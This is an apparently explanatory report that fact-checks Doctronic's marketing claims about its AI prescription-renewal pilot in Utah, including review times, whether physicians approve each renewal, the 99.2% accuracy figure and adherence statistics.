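Most of Doctronic's main claims are based on something true but go further than the evidence. Patients can probably finish the AI's questions in minutes, but nobody has published how long a renewal takes. Utah gave the company a permission that no AI company had held before, though only for renewals. The 99.2% figure comes from a real study, but that study was about urgent care. The claim that no physician needs to approve each renewal conflicts with every public account of how the pilot was running at the time.

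### Renewals "in minutes"

Doctronic tells patients on its Utah page (last updated July 23, 2026) that the whole process "takes just a few minutes." The Utah Department of Commerce also wrote in its January 6 announcement that patients could renew prescriptions "in minutes, anytime." Two days later, Pavelle gave a more cautious estimate, saying that it "almost always takes less than 30 minutes" from the start of the chat until a prescription is waiting at the pharmacy (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*).

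The patient's part could plausibly take a few minutes. The median AI session in Doctronic's urgent-care study lasted 8.4 minutes, and a renewal covers less, although the patient also has to prove his identity and photograph a label. The wait for a physician's approval in Phase One is harder to judge. A physician who has the AI's notes might need only a minute or two to review the request from the man on lisinopril, but it could sit in a queue first. The pharmacy then needs time to fill the prescription.

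Pavelle's 30-minute figure may include the physician's approval, since the pilot was already in Phase One when he spoke. But the service had been live for only about a month, and he gave no data. The signed agreement defines a suitable measure, the time from the patient's request until the prescription is sent to the pharmacy, but makes it a benchmark only for Phase Three.

The usual comparison also overstates how much time the service saves. According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic's blog post on the pilot cites an average wait of about 26 days for a new-patient appointment in major US cities, and more than 45 days in some markets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly wrote in its May memorandum that the AI could cut a wait of weeks or months to minutes. But most people who renew a long-term medicine already have a doctor, who may approve the request without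 seeing them. The 26-day figure is relevant mainly to people who have no doctor or have just moved.

The office listed shorter waits as a benefit the pilot could evaluate, and there is no further evidence for them. Doctronic could accurately advertise that the questions take a few minutes and that a physician then reviews the request. It could add a typical waiting time once it publishes one.

### Less work for which doctors?

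The January announcement also promised that the AI would ease "administrative burdens on clinicians" and let physicians "focus on higher-impact care." Doctronic had made the same argument in its proposal, citing in a footnote an American Medical Association article titled "Physicians can save 2 hours a day with annual prescription refills." The article supports the premise that renewals take up a lot of doctors' time, but the saving in its title comes from writing prescriptions that last a year, which doesn't require AI.

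The promise groups patients' usual doctors with Doctronic's own physicians. If the man on lisinopril goes to Doctronic, his usual doctor has one less request to handle, but in Phase One a Doctronic physician reviews it instead. Much of the work has therefore only moved from one doctor to another. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, Doctronic's physicians would have done 1,065 reviews, because a second physician looked at the 65 renewals the first had held back. Each review may be quicker than an ordinary renewal because the AI has already asked the questions, but neither Utah nor Doctronic has published review times.

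The large saving would come only in Phase Three, when physicians check a sample instead of every renewal.

The patient's usual doctor may not save much time either. A commentator interviewed by Drug Topics (2026) expected pharmacies to keep contacting the primary care provider for most patients, and said the service may not work for people without internet access. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that the original prescriber may not know about a renewal. In that case, the doctor may have to work out at the next appointment what the patient has been taking.

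The service can spare a patient's own doctor a request by having a Doctronic physician review it, but it is still unknown whether the service reduces the total amount of work.

### Does a physician approve each renewal?

On the same Utah page, Doctronic says that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal." It first published the page on February 25, 2026, when the pilot was in Phase One.

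State officials confirmed on April 21 that a physician was reviewing and approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. On June 25, the American College of Physicians still referred to physician review in the current phase. On July 6, Perrone reported that doctors reviewed all the orders and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Unless Utah approved that move within the next 17 days without announcing it, the statement was wrong when Doctronic last updated the page.

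The claim reasonably describes the plan from Phase Two on. Doctronic mentions "phased review protocols" in the same sentence, but a patient can't tell from this which phase applies to his request.

The company's March 24 funding announcement has the same problem. In it, Doctronic claimed that it became the first AI-native platform "to autonomously renew prescriptions" in December 2025. At that point, a physician still had to approve each prescription before it went to a pharmacy. Pavelle was more accurate when he told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop," although he added that the AI was "doing all the work."

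Some press coverage was similarly confusing. Nolan opens her article by saying the AI prescribes with "no doctor required," but later explains that a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine.

This is an odd exaggeration because it hides a safeguard. Autonomy may appeal to investors, but many patients would be glad to know a doctor checks the AI's work. Others may want to know for privacy reasons. Someone renewing the antidepressant sertraline might answer the software's questions differently if he knew a doctor would also read his answers.

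Doctronic also says on the page that patients don't need a doctor's appointment. This is accurate for most renewals, but Doctronic should add that a physician approves each renewal during Phase One.

### The first AI "to practice medicine"

The description of Doctronic's legal status became broader as it passed from the state to the company and then to a law firm.

| Date | Source | Description of the AI |
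|---|---|---|
| January 6, 2026 | Utah Department of Commerce | Can "legally participate in medical decision-making for prescription renewals" |
| January 6, 2026 | Same announcement | "First AI to legally prescribe routine refills" |
| March 24, 2026 | Doctronic | "First AI system legally authorized to practice medicine in the United States" |
| Undated, on the same funding round | Torys | Adds that the AI may do so "autonomously" |

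Doctronic's use of the word "first" is accurate. Even Bressman (2026), a critic, writes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that letting an AI prescribe independently is a threshold "no one has ever crossed."

The phrase "practice medicine" is much too broad. Doctors diagnose illnesses and start, change or stop treatment, and Utah's waiver doesn't let the AI do any of these. It covers renewals of listed medicines at their existing dose, and the agreement excludes everything else on Doctronic's website.

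"Authorized" is closer to the truth, because the agreement says Doctronic may use its AI to authorize a renewal. But much of the waiver is only a promise not to enforce certain rules, as Mello describes it in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The agreement also says it is not "an endorsement or approval" of Doctronic's use of AI.

Doctronic's legal terms contradict its press release. In the release, Doctronic tells investors that its AI is practicing medicine, but its current terms for patients treat each Utah renewal as the named physician's practice of medicine. Athni also points out in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* that Doctronic markets its product as an AI doctor while stating that it is unlicensed and doesn't practice medicine.

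The phrase "in the United States" is also misleading, because the permission applies only in Utah. Bressman calls the renewal software's federal legal status at least "unsettled" and argues that the software meets the Food and Drug Administration's definition of a medical device.

Doctronic's claim to be "first" applies only to state permission. UpDoc has since obtained federal clearance, as a medical device, for a language model that deals with patients, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods. The clearance doesn't allow UpDoc's AI to practice medicine either, and the firm expects such products to keep supporting clinicians rather than making treatment decisions independently.

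A more accurate description would be that Doctronic is the first company a US state has allowed to test AI renewal of existing prescriptions.

### From compatible plans to "99% Accuracy"

Doctronic says on its Utah page that clinicians "agreed with Doctronic's treatment plans in 99.2% of cases." The figure comes from the 500-visit study, in which GPT-4 judged the paired written treatment plans compatible in 496 of the 500 visits. The researchers didn't ask the clinicians whether they agreed with Doctronic's plans.

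Later descriptions of the figure left out more of its context. When the pilot became public, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. In an article about renewals that never mentions urgent care, Nolan reported that the system matches "human clinician decisions" 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's *AI Powered Care + World Class Doctors*, on the website of its medical group, uses the heading "99% Accuracy," though the text under it refers to treatment plans.

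Doctronic acknowledges in *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025) that the study measured agreement rather than "correctness," and that having access to the AI's notes could have influenced the doctors.

In Utah's data from May 2026, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When Doctronic updated its Utah page two months later, it still answered the question of whether the service is safe with the 99.2% figure from urgent care and left out the 91%. This is probably the company's most misleading claim, because it advertised the more flattering figure when it had one specifically for renewals.

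The founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the service in its first year. If 20,000 patients each made one request, a reader of the advertised figure might expect physicians to disagree with the AI on 0.8% of requests, or 160. At the pilot's rates, the AI would recommend about 14,400 renewals, and a physician would want more information on about 1,300 of them. Many of those would turn out to be fine, but someone would still have to check about eight times as many cases as the advertised figure would imply.

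John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Nolan that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale, and that "accuracy claims do not replace clinical judgment."

The claim of "zero clinical hallucinations" is even less relevant to renewals. A renewal AI starts with a diagnosis and a drug that a clinician has already chosen, so its most likely mistake is to miss something, such as a new medicine or a recent fainting spell. Omissions didn't count as hallucinations in the study.

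For renewals, Doctronic should advertise the 91% figure and disclose that its own physicians did the reviewing. If it also cites the 99.2% figure, it should label it as agreement in urgent care.

### The "#1 AI doctor"

Doctronic calls itself "the #1 AI doctor" on the Utah page without citing a ranking, survey or date. In its proposal to the state, it also described its product as "the world's best artificial intelligence health assistant" without offering a comparison.

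None of Doctronic's published figures shows how it compares with its competitors. The page displays a score of 4.8 on the review site Trustpilot but no competitor's score. The 500-visit study compared the AI with clinicians, not with other AI systems. Doctronic might mean that it has the most users, but its user figures are inconsistent.

Doctronic claims "more than ten million patients served" on an older, undated page, *Your Health Journey Starts Here*. Oskowitz counted nearly 3 million unique users in July 2026. Union Square Ventures reported ten million conversations when it announced its seed investment, so someone at Doctronic probably counted conversations as patients.

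Some other claims on that page can't be checked. Doctronic promises "quality care in seconds," which can only describe the time the AI takes to reply. It also quotes an unnamed human resources director at an unnamed Fortune 500 company, crediting it with a 40% reduction in expensive urgent care visits. The page doesn't give the number of employees or the period, or mention what else changed.

The phone number on the medical group's page comes from a range that American phone companies set aside for fiction, so it looks like a placeholder that nobody replaced. This is minor compared with the "99% Accuracy" claim, but it suggests that the company doesn't check its marketing pages very carefully.

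Calling software a doctor could become a legal problem too. Athni describes several state laws on AI and professional titles. California bars AI systems from using letters such as "MD" and from falsely implying that a user is dealing with a licensed clinician. Oregon reserves nursing titles for humans, and Tennessee prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under its existing medical licensing law, alleging that one of the company's chatbots had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and made up a license number.

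Doctronic's position is different because people can tell from "AI doctor" that they are dealing with software, and the company's terms of service state that the software has no license. But a patient who also reads that the AI is "legally authorized to practice medicine" could easily conclude that it is licensed. "AI health assistant," which Doctronic used in its proposal, is a better description. The company has published no basis for the "#1" claim.

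### Where the figures on missed medicines come from

Doctronic and the state have justified the program with four figures about missed medicines and renewals. Two have a documented source.

| Figure | Who has used it | Source they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 deaths a year | Pavelle, Utah's AI office | The office cites peer-reviewed literature |
| $100 billion a year, or $100 billion to $300 billion | Both founders, Utah's AI office | A 2017 paper from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cited in Doctronic's proposal |
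| Renewals are 80% of medication activity | Utah Department of Commerce | None |
| 30% of non-adherence is due to friction | Pavelle | None |

To their credit, the founders usually cite $100 billion, the bottom of the range. But Oskowitz and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy both call the expense "avoidable," and Pavelle calls the deaths "preventable." The office is more careful about the deaths, writing only that non-adherence is "associated with" them. People who miss their medicines may be sicker or poorer than those who take them, so some would have died or needed expensive care even if they had taken them.

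The 80% figure depends on what "medication activity" means, which the Utah Department of Commerce doesn't define. If the man on lisinopril gets a 90-day supply with three refills, the pharmacy dispenses the drug four times in about a year. He needs only one new authorization in that time, because the three refills, or 75% of the total, require no new decision. If the 80% includes ordinary refills like these, most of that activity is unrelated to Doctronic's service.

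On its Utah page, Doctronic also claims that being unable to get a renewal in time is "one of the most common reasons" people miss doses. It cites no evidence, and Pavelle's own estimate doesn't offer much support, since it attributes 30% of the problem to friction of every kind and so leaves 70% to other causes. Faster renewals don't help people who forget their pills, or who stop taking them because of side effects or because they feel well.

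Even the 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, as Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, and a free renewal doesn't help them pay for it.

By a rough calculation, the possible benefit is much smaller than the totals. Thirty percent of 125,000 deaths and $100 billion is 37,500 deaths and $30 billion. If expired prescriptions cause a tenth of the friction, they would account for 3,750 deaths and $3 billion nationwide. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so its share would be about 38 deaths and $30 million a year.

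The one-tenth share is an assumption, and the true share could be higher or lower. If it is one-tenth, the result is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that everyone with an expired prescription uses Doctronic, that the AI can renew the drug, and that nobody would have obtained it another way. Preventing even a few deaths could justify the program if the AI's mistakes caused less harm than the program prevented. The national totals can't show whether the program prevents deaths or whether its benefits exceed the harm from its mistakes.

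The company could accurately argue that missed medicines do a lot of harm, that expired prescriptions cause an unknown share of it, and that the pilot could help measure how much of that share faster renewals prevent.

### The advertising clause and Utah's own announcement

The agreement bars Doctronic from mentioning that it is a party "in any advertising, media or promotional materials" without written approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The company has publicized the arrangement widely, including in its funding announcement and on its Utah page. The office may have approved those materials, so the publicity doesn't show that Doctronic broke the clause. The state clearly accepted some publicity, since its January announcement quotes both founders. Neither side appears to have published any written approvals.

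The clause gives the office a way to correct misleading claims. If the office approved the Utah page, it could have asked Doctronic to state that a physician was still approving every renewal. But the clause covers only materials that mention the agreement, so it wouldn't apply to the "99% Accuracy" claim on a page that doesn't mention Utah.

The state's announcement was not much more careful. The Utah Department of Commerce called the agreement a "groundbreaking partnership" and wrote that the AI lets patients "safely renew" prescriptions, months before it had published any results. It described missed medicines as one of the largest drivers of "preventable health outcomes," presumably meaning bad outcomes. Doctronic uses the same phrase on its Utah page, so one probably copied it from the other, or both took it from a shared draft.

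The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page about the pilot also repeats a promise from Doctronic's proposal. Doctronic wrote that delegating repetitive tasks to its AI "can reduce clinician workload, improve refill continuity" and expand access. The office improved the wording by changing "can" to "could" when it wrote that the system "could lighten clinician workload, improve refill continuity, and expand patient access."

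State officials became more careful once the pilot drew criticism. About three months after the launch, the office added a statement to the same page that it doesn't endorse any product and doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. In their April letter to the medical board, officials wrote that the state and the Utah Department of Commerce "do not promote any private company." That claim is hard to reconcile with the January announcement, which Doctronic can still quote when it tells investors or other states that its AI was the first to prescribe legally.
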